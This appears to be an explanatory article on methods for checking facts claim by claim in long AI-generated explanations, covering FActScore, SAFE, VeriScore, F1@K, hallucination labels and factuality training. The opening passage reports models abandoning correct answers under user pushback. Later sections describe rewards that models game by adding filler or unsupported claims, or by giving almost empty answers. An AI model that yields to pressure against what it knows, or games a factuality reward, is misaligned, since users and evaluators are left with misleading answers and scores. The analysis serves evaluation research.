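The first replies look much better than Gemini 3 Flash's, but the models, questions and grading rules all differ. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, and a human checker agreed with 86% of the verdicts sampled from these questions. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but failures were common after five. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, that reasoning often still contained the correct position when the model gave in, so many of these failures were not due to a lack of knowledge.

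## How are the facts in an explanation checked one by one?

Language models can do part of the error marking that Sachdeva and colleagues' experts did by hand, and much faster. A model splits the answer into short claims, a search system retrieves evidence for each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

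Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split answers into claims because whole sentences were too coarse to grade. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers therefore graded "atomic facts", which are short sentences containing one piece of information each:

precision = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

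A model's score is its average precision over the questions it doesn't decline to answer.

This formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source contains no contradictions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they nearly meet these conditions. They asked three systems to write about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a model's list of the facts in each biography, and other freelancers then checked the facts against Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography. When two freelancers labeled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system wrote them.

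InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems' biographies, facts near the end were less likely to be supported than those near the beginning.

A fact can also fail the check without being false. The researchers examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity and found that five were subjective and three were mislabeled. In another case, Wikipedia contained contradictory information.

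To avoid paying freelancers, Min and colleagues also automated the process. InstructGPT extracts the facts, a search system finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another model judges each fact "true" or "false". For each of the three systems evaluated, the best version came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single version was best for all of them. A total can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because facts wrongly accepted and facts wrongly rejected cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but it overestimated some totals because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts.

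Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. The small models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had a precision of about 40%, although Vicuna's biographies contained 46 facts on average and Alpaca's only 17. Min and colleagues also describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen.

### Search results in place of Wikipedia

One Wikipedia article may cover most of a biography, but a "why" question often draws on several subjects. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which checks facts with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. They tested models on LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. *FactAlign* (2024) notes that SAFE's procedure adds a request for as many details and examples as possible, so the answers are probably longer than people would normally get.

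SAFE extracts claims with a prompt adapted from FActScore's. A model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "his" with a name. FActScore could skip this step because it compared every fact with one known article, but a search query has to name its subject. Next, the model decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. If so, it writes up to five search queries, reads the results and gives a verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for a single claim.

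SAFE's relevance check can discard relevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts containing 211 claims. The check removed 11% of the claims, and 58% of those were relevant. That is only about 13 mistakes, so the rate is uncertain. One of the wrongly removed claims gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in reply to a question about what castles looked like inside. Song and colleagues also point out that SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with human ones only on FActScore's biographies, although they applied it to 38 topics.

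### Leaving out what nobody can check

Song and colleagues mainly object that FActScore and SAFE treat everything in an answer as checkable. Nearly everything in a biography can be checked, but explanations often contain analogies, advice and hypothetical examples. One answer in their paper compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape, and SAFE extracts the comparison as a claim. A search is unlikely to confirm it, so a comparison that might help the reader lowers the score.

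VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as claims that describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" describes a state. Its extraction instructions exclude opinions, advice, hypotheticals, stories and personal experiences.

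The extraction model works through an answer one sentence at a time, using a sliding window. Its input is the question, the target sentence, up to three sentences before it and up to one after it. The model extracts claims only from the target sentence but uses the other sentences to fill in names and other missing details. Filling in these details during extraction replaces SAFE's separate rewriting step.

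VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and collects only the title, link and short excerpt of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. Song and colleagues started with three verdicts (supported, contradicted and inconclusive), but they found few direct contradictions and merged the last two into "unsupported". An unsupported claim may therefore be false, or true but missing from the excerpts.

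Some later methods distinguish false claims from unverified ones. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each claim is true from all the passages that support or contradict it, giving reliable sources more weight. It labels a claim true above 0.5, false below 0.5, and unverified at exactly 0.5, where a claim stays if there is no evidence either way. Another model then rewrites the answer to correct the problems.

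Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used this method to build VELI5, which contains 17,522 answers to questions from the ELI5 forum and corrections to those answers. Half of the answers are top-voted replies, and the other half are deliberately inaccurate answers from a language model. FactCorrector produced the corrections, so they may contain its mistakes.

To see how well VeriScore separates checkable from uncheckable material, Song and colleagues counted the verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to different kinds of prompts:

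| Prompts | Claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Continue a passage from a recent non-fiction book | 2.31 |
| LongFact | 2.24 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| History questions from r/AskHistorians | 1.90 |
| ELI5 | 1.71 |
| Factual questions with short answers (FreshQA) | 1.00 |
| Ordinary chatbot requests (ShareGPT) | 0.92 |
| Write a story | 0.03 |

The near-zero figure for stories suggests that the filter works. ELI5 answers have only modestly fewer claims per sentence than biographies, so even a simple explanation contains many claims to check. ELI5 claims are also longer, averaging 12 words in samples of 200, compared with 7 for FActScore's facts about people.

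### Comparing the extracted claims

Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, including forum replies, biographies, stories and web pages. The raters chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They picked VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. Of the 26 times they picked SAFE's, they marked 19 as difficult. All three raters agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77, much higher than in most studies that ask raters which answer is better.

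SAFE listed claims such as "3.2 is a number". It also split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. An error in such a description could count several times.

However, the test favored VeriScore in two ways. The raters' instructions described exactly what VeriScore was designed to do. To save time and money, the researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims. Still, the raters preferred VeriScore's lists even for biographies, the type of text SAFE's original prompt was written for.

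### Extracting claims from the stale-bread answer

Here is how VeriScore's rules might apply to the forum's answer about Oreos and bread, though a model could divide the claims differently. The first row paraphrases the original sentence:

| Sentence in the answer | Verifiable claims |
|---|---|
| The moisture in the food, relative to the moisture in the air, explains the difference | 1. Whether food softens or hardens as it goes stale depends on how its moisture compares with the air's |
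| Oreo? | None |
| Drier than air, they gain moisture and turn soft | 2. Oreos are drier than air<br>3. Oreos gain moisture as they go stale<br>4. Oreos turn soft as they go stale |
| Loaf of bread? | None |
| More moist than air, it loses moisture and dries up | 5. Bread is moister than air<br>6. Bread loses moisture as it goes stale<br>7. Bread dries up as it goes stale |
| Kitchen hack: put a slice of bread in with cookies | None, because this is advice |

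Claims 2 to 7 are broadly true of food left in the open. Claim 1 is faulty because bread also hardens in a sealed bag. If the checker rejects claim 1 and accepts the rest, the answer's precision is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. If the search results repeat the popular drying theory, the checker may accept all seven. Either way, claim 1 has the same weight as claim 4, which only restates part of the question. The storage tip doesn't affect the score, even though following it could ruin Oreos.

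Splitting an explanation further can remove the link between cause and effect. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about the martial artist Chuck Norris, whose victory in a 1968 championship supposedly "solidified" his reputation. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether one led to the other. Answer B similarly says that bread firms up mainly because of its starch. "Bread firms up" and "starch becomes more orderly" could both be true even if the starch had little to do with the firming. Keeping the word "because" requires a longer claim, which is harder to check. Song and colleagues describe their definition as a working one, partly because it doesn't settle whether the sentence about Norris contains one claim or several.

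*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. It draws a graph of the people, things and ideas in a sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects, including as cause and effect. If everything is connected and no two items are more than three lines apart, a model checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the model checks each connection separately while still reading the full sentence. If any connections remain uncertain, the method combines them into new claims and searches again.

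In the researchers' dataset of 5,020 sentences, 88.6% of the connected graphs were compact enough for a single check. Checking a graph all at once lets the checker see the causal link expressed by "because", but it loses some of the detail that Min and colleagues wanted, since a sentence with one false connection and four true ones gets the same verdict as one that is entirely false.

### How F1@K combines precision and length

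A model could get perfect precision by making one safe claim. To prevent this, SAFE introduced F1@K, which also takes into account how many supported claims an answer contains. VeriScore uses the same score:

precision = S ÷ C

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

C is the number of claims in the answer, S is the number that evidence supports, and K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. If S is zero, the score is zero. (The formula for S in the VeriScore paper includes an extra division by C. This must be a misprint, since the text calls S a number of claims, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues print it as a plain count.)

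Suppose K is 12 and two answers have these results:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Longer | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The longer answer wins despite having three times as many unsupported claims. If K were 9 or less, the shorter answer would win.

F1@K can also reward guessing. Until an answer reaches K supported claims, the score simplifies to 2 × S ÷ (C + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the shorter answer, that threshold is 36%. Training a model to maximize F1@K would therefore encourage it to add claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported.

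The choice of K can change scores substantially. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on LongFact with K set to 64, but 66.4 with K set to 178. Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 21 for ELI5 and 26 for biographies. Adding several wordy models to the comparison could therefore raise K and lower the scores of concise models, even if the concise models' answers stayed the same.

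Song and colleagues found a related problem on FreshQA, where K was 4. GPT-4o had a slightly larger share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% to 72.7%), but it scored lower because its answers averaged 3.4 claims and Haiku's averaged 5.5, even though the questions mostly needed short answers.

With K at 21, the forum's answer about bread would score 0.43 if six of its seven claims passed, and only 0.50 if all seven did. These low scores would correctly reflect that something was missing, but any 14 additional supported claims would raise the 0.50 to 1, even if they were about the history of the Oreo and didn't help answer the question.

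### Weighting facts by importance

*Beyond Precision* replaces K with a list of facts that a good answer should include. The method retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them in the same way as VeriScore, and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). With equal weight on the two ratings, the formulas are:

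importance = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all the facts on the list

Suppose the list for stale bread has three facts:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starch returns to a more orderly structure and stiffens the bread | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| An unwrapped loaf loses water | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Boussingault showed in 1852 that sealed bread goes stale | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

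The forum's answer covers only the loss of water, so its ordinary recall is 0.33 and its weighted recall is 0.36. Answer B covers starch and water, so its ordinary recall is 0.67. Its weighted recall is higher, at 0.93, because it omits only a historical detail. Unlike F1@K, weighted recall wouldn't improve if the forum's answer added facts about the history of the Oreo.

The paper tests six models on biographies, LongFact and LongForm, a set of prompts that a language model wrote to match existing texts. These are the ranges across the six models, with every fact on the list counted equally:

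| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm | 20–33% | 4–9% |

The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. This is true for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Models also covered the few facts ranked most important more reliably than the whole list.

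Writing more was an inefficient way to cover the facts on the list. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per listed fact and had the highest recall (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini made about five and had almost the same recall (42.6%) with the highest precision (38.6%).

The method checks claims against the documents it retrieved for the question, which contained only 7 to 11 distinct facts on average. Most of the claims that failed were absent from those documents, not contradicted by them, so the low precision figures don't mean that most of the models' claims were false.

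Recall depends on the same documents. If they all gave drying as the cause of stale bread, the list would omit starch, and Answer A would look complete. The paper acknowledges that missing, noisy or conflicting sources can distort recall, and suggests giving more weight to reliable ones.

### Cost and speed

Checking claims one by one is expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on commercial models to evaluate 400 of GPT-4o's answers, about $2.60 each. They then trained two smaller models to extract and verify the claims. Using them removed most of this cost but was still slow. Extracting the claims from 400 answers took about four hours on one graphics processor.

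*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes VeriScore's slowness to the number of separate calls it makes. A typical answer in the paper's tests had 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore therefore called the extraction model 14 times, searched Google 23 times and called the verification model 23 times. These 60 calls took about 100 seconds.

VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, which reduces the number of searches from 23 to 14. It then gives the whole answer and all the search results to one model, which lists the claims and labels them in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on VeriScore's output. They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall, but the average times in their paper, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a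 factor of about 4.5. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups for individual answers.

VeriFastScore, the faster method, gives results similar to VeriScore's. Their scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. VeriFastScore found 84% of VeriScore's claims but gave about a fifth of those a different label. One of the researchers checked 401 claims by hand. None were invented, and 8.5% had the wrong label, usually because VeriFastScore had accepted an unsupported claim. VeriFastScore also missed claims in 29% of the answers.

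VeriFastScore's version of F1@K counts all of an answer's claims toward recall, including unsupported ones. In the example with K at 12, this raises the shorter answer's score from 0.73 to 0.82, the same as the longer answer's. F1@K scores from the two tools are therefore not interchangeable.

Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of searches much further with EAVer, a system that groups claims about the same subject. If EAVer is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise, it searches for the whole group together and writes a short summary of the results, which it can reuse for later claims. The researchers trained it on 1,447 examples of this process written by Claude Opus 4.8.

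The table compares EAVer with earlier methods and with Claude Opus 4.8 working from memory. The number of searches is an average over two datasets. The other columns are results on FaStFact-Bench, where people labeled the claims. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims.

| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
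| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% | 62.1 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42% | 72.2 |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 36% | 74.1 |

These results cover only claims worded much like one on the human list. FActScore and VeriScore often divided answers into claims differently, so many of their claims didn't count. Even so, more searching didn't guarantee better verdicts. SAFE searched the most and accepted the largest share of unsupported claims, while Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all four older methods without searching.

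EAVer's confidence is only a rough guide to when it needs to search. On a second dataset, its verdicts were correct for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often sound familiar, which leads to vague searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Low-confidence claims often contain unusual names or technical terms, which make it easier to find the right page.

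Skipping searches is riskiest for popular misconceptions. A model that had learned the theory that bread goes stale by drying out might accept claim 1 with high confidence and skip the search that could find evidence against it.

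## What do claim-by-claim scores show, and how far can they be trusted?

VeriScore's "unsupported" label covers both false claims and claims that are merely hard to look up. To see how large each group is, Song and colleagues took 320 claims from models' answers to eight kinds of prompts, including biographies, ELI5 questions and requests for stories. Three annotators divided up the claims and read the search results that VeriScore would use. They reached these verdicts:

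| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: the results don't settle part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: some results support the claim and others contradict it | 7 | 2.2% |

All three annotators checked the same 50 claims and agreed on 82% of them (Fleiss' kappa 0.73), so careless labeling doesn't explain the large inconclusive group. Some claims were too vague to look up. For example, one claim was that a journal had published "a systematic review" in 2019 on sex differences in the effects of nicotine, without identifying the review. In other cases, the search results covered the parts of a claim but not the connection between them.

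### From unsupported claims to a hallucination rate

The hallucination rate for this sample is 45% if every unsupported claim counts as a hallucination, but 2.8% if only contradicted claims count. The share of false claims probably lies between these figures, depending on how many of the 135 inconclusive claims are false. The overall rate would be 7% if a tenth of them were false and 24% if half were.

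Explanations may be especially likely to produce inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues read 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers to ELI5 questions and its continuations of non-fiction books. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims. The accepted claims resembled sentences from an encyclopedia, and the search results often repeated them almost word for word. The rejected claims had no direct evidence against them. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. Another was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, which a reader could judge only from many documents.

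Automatic checkers also misread the evidence they find. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compare VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims with the independent labels of two team members. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The evidence supported the other 35% of rejected claims.

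This can change a score considerably. In one set of biographies, VeriScore accepted 35% of the claims. If the error rates from the 300 labeled claims applied, the evidence would support about 57% of the biographies' claims (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). The correction is rough, because the two people disagreed on 22% of the labeled claims and decided that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. But it suggests that a low VeriScore overstates how much of an answer lacks support.

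### Can an explanation be false if all its parts are true?

A deeper objection, illustrated by the Chuck Norris example, is that splitting an explanation into claims can discard the connections between them. Song and colleagues give another example, an answer about Andrew Johnson, the US president impeached in 1868. According to the answer, his impeachment set a precedent that impeachment is for serious misconduct, not political disagreements. Splitting this sentence produces a checkable event and an opinion about when impeachment is justified. Neither part includes the historical claim that the event led people to accept the opinion.

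The two answers about stale bread show why keeping the connection doesn't fully solve the problem:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Split into parts | Bread is moister than air. Bread loses water. Bread goes hard. | Bread firms up. Its starch becomes more orderly. |
| Connection kept | Bread goes hard because it loses water. | Bread firms up mainly because its starch becomes more orderly. |

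If the checker splits the sentences into separate claims, every claim is broadly true and both answers get full marks. If it keeps the causal links, it has to search for the cause of staling. Popular pages may attribute staling to drying while food-science pages attribute it to starch, and VeriScore rejects a claim that some search results support and others contradict. Both answers could then fail, and the score would again not show which explanation is better.

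Only seven of Song and colleagues' 320 claims had conflicting evidence, so sources may rarely disagree openly, although staling is a likely exception. A method that gives reliable sources more weight, as FactCorrector does, would be more likely to tell the two answers apart.

### Splitting answers versus judging them whole

If splitting loses important information, a grader who reads the whole answer should sometimes do better. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with language models as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another answer, which it had to label as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four sets of instructions:

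- Split the answer into claims and check each against the reference.
- Judge the whole answer for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Split both.

The questions came from three datasets, with 200 from each. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, ASQA contains ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI contains questions with many correct answers. For every question, the judges graded an exact copy of the reference and a faulty answer. On TruthfulQA, the faulty answer was false, typically a common misconception. On the other two datasets, it contained only half of the expected answers. These are the ranges of accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite:

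| Instructions | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
| Judge the whole answer | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
| Split the reference | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Split both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

Splitting the answer into claims worked well for catching misconceptions, slightly better than judging the answer whole, but badly for catching omissions, because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't include the missing ones. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the half-complete answers when it split the answer, 46.5% when it judged the answer whole, and 87% when it split the reference. In a smaller test, telling the judge to consider completeness didn't close the gap between splitting the answer and judging it whole. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than whole-answer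 judging on ASQA and 63–69% more on QAMPARI.

The ranking depends on how strictly labelers treat omissions. Zhang also labeled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers originally labeled partial. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out its passage, which the reference also covered. With Zhang's labels, splitting the answer into claims beat judging it whole by one or two answers for every judge, and splitting the reference came last. Those differences are tiny, and the labels come from one person. But in another test, splitting the reference led judges to accept only 16% to 38% of full answers written by models. Few explanations cover everything in a particular reference, so this method could reject many good ones.

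These results don't directly test whether splitting an answer into claims hides a false "because". The faulty answers stated misconceptions or left things out, and Zhang constructed none that wrongly connected true statements. The results do show that claim lists can miss a fault that lies outside the individual claims. A direct test would need reliable references and pairs of answers that contain the same true facts but connect them differently.

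### How the definition of hallucination changes the labels

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much labels depend on whether "hallucination" means unsupported or false. They collected three small models' answers to 300 questions with short reference answers, and one person labeled all 900 answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, but true details missing from the reference were acceptable. A second person labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them (kappa 0.81).

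The researchers then had language models label the same answers under two definitions. Under the strict definition, any claim that the reference doesn't support is a hallucination. The factual definition matches the human labeler's rule. They also tested an entailment model and two older similarity scores. Adding up the results for all 900 answers gives these figures:

| Source of the labels | Definition | Labeled as hallucinations | Labels that differ from the human's |
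|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Factual | 45% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | Strict | 71% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | Factual | 44% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 49% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual | 44% | 12% |
| Entailment model | Strict | 96% | 53% |
| ROUGE-L | Similarity to the reference | 30% | 29% |
| BERTScore | Similarity to the reference | 47% | 30% |

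Changing the definition nearly halved the hallucination rate that GPT-5.4 reported as a judge, although the answers stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels under both definitions. The study doesn't establish why the change affected the two judges so differently. A benchmark with vague instructions could therefore give very different results depending on its judge.

As with FActScore's totals, a rate can be plausible even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. BERTScore's rate was only two percentage points from the human rate, but it wrongly flagged 146 answers and missed 123 that it should have flagged.

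Valjakka and colleagues tested whether extra detail caused the false alarms. They took 138 answers that both people had accepted and cut each one down to its core without changing the remaining words, which reduced the average length from 48 words to 16. Under the strict definition, GPT-5 mini flagged 53% of the full answers but only 23% of the short ones. Using these strict labels to train or choose a model would therefore reward it for leaving out true explanations.

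The factual definition also became less reliable as answers got longer. The three best judges disagreed with the human labeler on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A typical ELI5 answer is longer than the limit of 96 or 128 tokens on these answers, so its labels would be even less reliable if the trend continued.

### What bad labels do to rankings of detectors

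Researchers use such labels to evaluate hallucination detectors, which are meant to predict whether an answer is wrong without using a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several detectors' results under two sets of labels. One set follows a common rule that counts an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3. For the other set, GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was correct.

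The ROUGE-L rule penalizes complete sentences. If the reference is one word and a model includes it in a correct ten-word answer, the ROUGE-L score is 2 × 1 ÷ (10 + 1), or 0.18, so the answer counts as a hallucination. A detector that responds only to length can therefore appear to recognize false answers.

The table shows results for a Mistral model answering factoid questions from Google searches. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a random hallucinated answer than to a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

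| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | How varied the model's internal signals are | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | How consistent those signals are across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

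With the ROUGE-L labels, eRank came first and semantic entropy fourth, but with GPT-4o mini's labels, semantic entropy came first. On a Llama model's answers to the same questions, eRank fell from first place to fourth. The paper reports that perplexity's score fell 45.9% on the Mistral answers, but this figure is the drop divided by the new score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%, which still leaves a seemingly good detector little better than guessing.

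GPT-4o mini's labels are better than ROUGE-L's but not perfect. The researchers had three people check 200 answers, choosing many on which the two sets of labels disagreed. People agreed with 74% of the answers GPT-4o mini labeled as hallucinations, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. Valjakka and colleagues' results suggest that a different judge or definition could change the ranking again.

### Does a model's score on biographies predict its score on explanations?

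Song and colleagues used VeriScore to test 16 models on six kinds of prompts, scoring 50 answers per model for each kind. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. GPT-4o had the highest average, 66.5 out of 100. The best model with downloadable weights, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 58.5.

The more lasting finding is that a model's rank can change substantially from one task to another:

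| Model | Biographies | Rank | ELI5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 1 | 71.7 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 1106 | 38.1 | 8 | 42.8 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37.6 | 9 | 56.2 | 12 |
| OLMo 7B | 19.4 | 14 | 58.8 | 8 (tied) |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 14.1 | 15 | 57.9 | 11 |

Qwen1.5, a very small model, did much worse than Claude 3 Sonnet on biographies but slightly better on ELI5 questions. A likely reason is that biographies require facts about particular people, which small models often lack, while many ELI5 answers use general knowledge that is common on the web.

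Length probably contributes too, because VeriScore uses F1@K, which favors answers with more supported claims. Across all the prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's version 1106 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and version 0613 wrote about 16. On ELI5, version 1106 scored 42.8 and version 0613 scored 62.9. Song and colleagues attribute version 1106's low scores to its shorter answers. A model's low ELI5 score may therefore reflect shorter answers rather than more mistakes.

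### Training models to score higher

Several research groups have trained models to make more claims that are supported by evidence, and have reported higher scores. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five of these methods. They first followed each method's original setup as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME, for instance, did improve factual precision on biographies, but its developers had also reported that it did not make answers less helpful. In their tests, FLAME's answers were preferred to those of an ordinarily trained model 51% of the time, compared with 38% in the reproduction.

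The researchers then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored its long answers with VeriScore. They also used a language model to remove claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. The table shows the average precision, with the relevance-filtered figure after the slash:

| Model | Claims per biography | Biographies | Other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 35.1% / 28.3% | 61.8% / 49.1% |
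| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% / 29.4% | 62.1% / 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% / 28.4% | 59.8% / 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% / 23.7% | 58.2% / 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% / 30.1% | 62.4% / 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% / 37.2% | 10.1% / 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it learned to give extremely short answers, averaging less than one claim per biography. Its developers designed its training for short-answer questions. The only other significant improvement was in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies after relevance filtering, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342.

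FactGRPO illustrates how a reward can encourage the wrong behavior. If S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, the main part of its reward is:

S ÷ (1 + T)

In FactGRPO's reward, an answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 gets 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, while an answer with 16 out of 20 gets 16 ÷ 21, or 0.76, even though their precision is the same. The reward also includes a term for relevance, but this had little influence, so the model could raise its reward by adding true statements that didn't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Filler was about as common in long answers from the other methods, so FactGRPO's reward failed to discourage filler that the models already produced.

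The comparison doesn't rule out that these methods can work. The researchers used one small model, trained each method only once and updated only a small set of added weights. They gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published amount of training. Their own check also showed that VeriScore wrongly rejects many claims, which could hide a modest improvement.

### Leaving out what the model doesn't know

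*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from teaching models to leave out doubtful statements. Its method, calibration-aware generation, uses 5,000 ELI5 questions for the main training stage. A model first reasons about each question and writes an answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning, and a step is labelled reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then revises the answer, removing or softening anything that came from an unreliable step. The model learns to produce both the reliability labels and the revised answers, so it doesn't need a search engine when it answers new questions.

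For three smaller models, two of which appear in the table below, the researchers added a stage in which a larger trained model corrected the smaller one's output. They also compared their method with training a model to abstain when it was likely to be wrong, and with using VeriScore directly as a reward. The table shows average VeriScore results, out of 100, on five sets of prompts:

| Model | Before training | Abstain when unsure | VeriScore as reward | Main method | With added stage |
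|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 | – |

Declining to answer lowers the score sharply because an answer with no supported claims gets zero. Leaving out individual statements avoids this penalty. The trained Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter, yet their scores rose.

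Luo and colleagues also tested whether the reliability labels affected what the model wrote. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. This is good evidence that the model selects content based on the labels.

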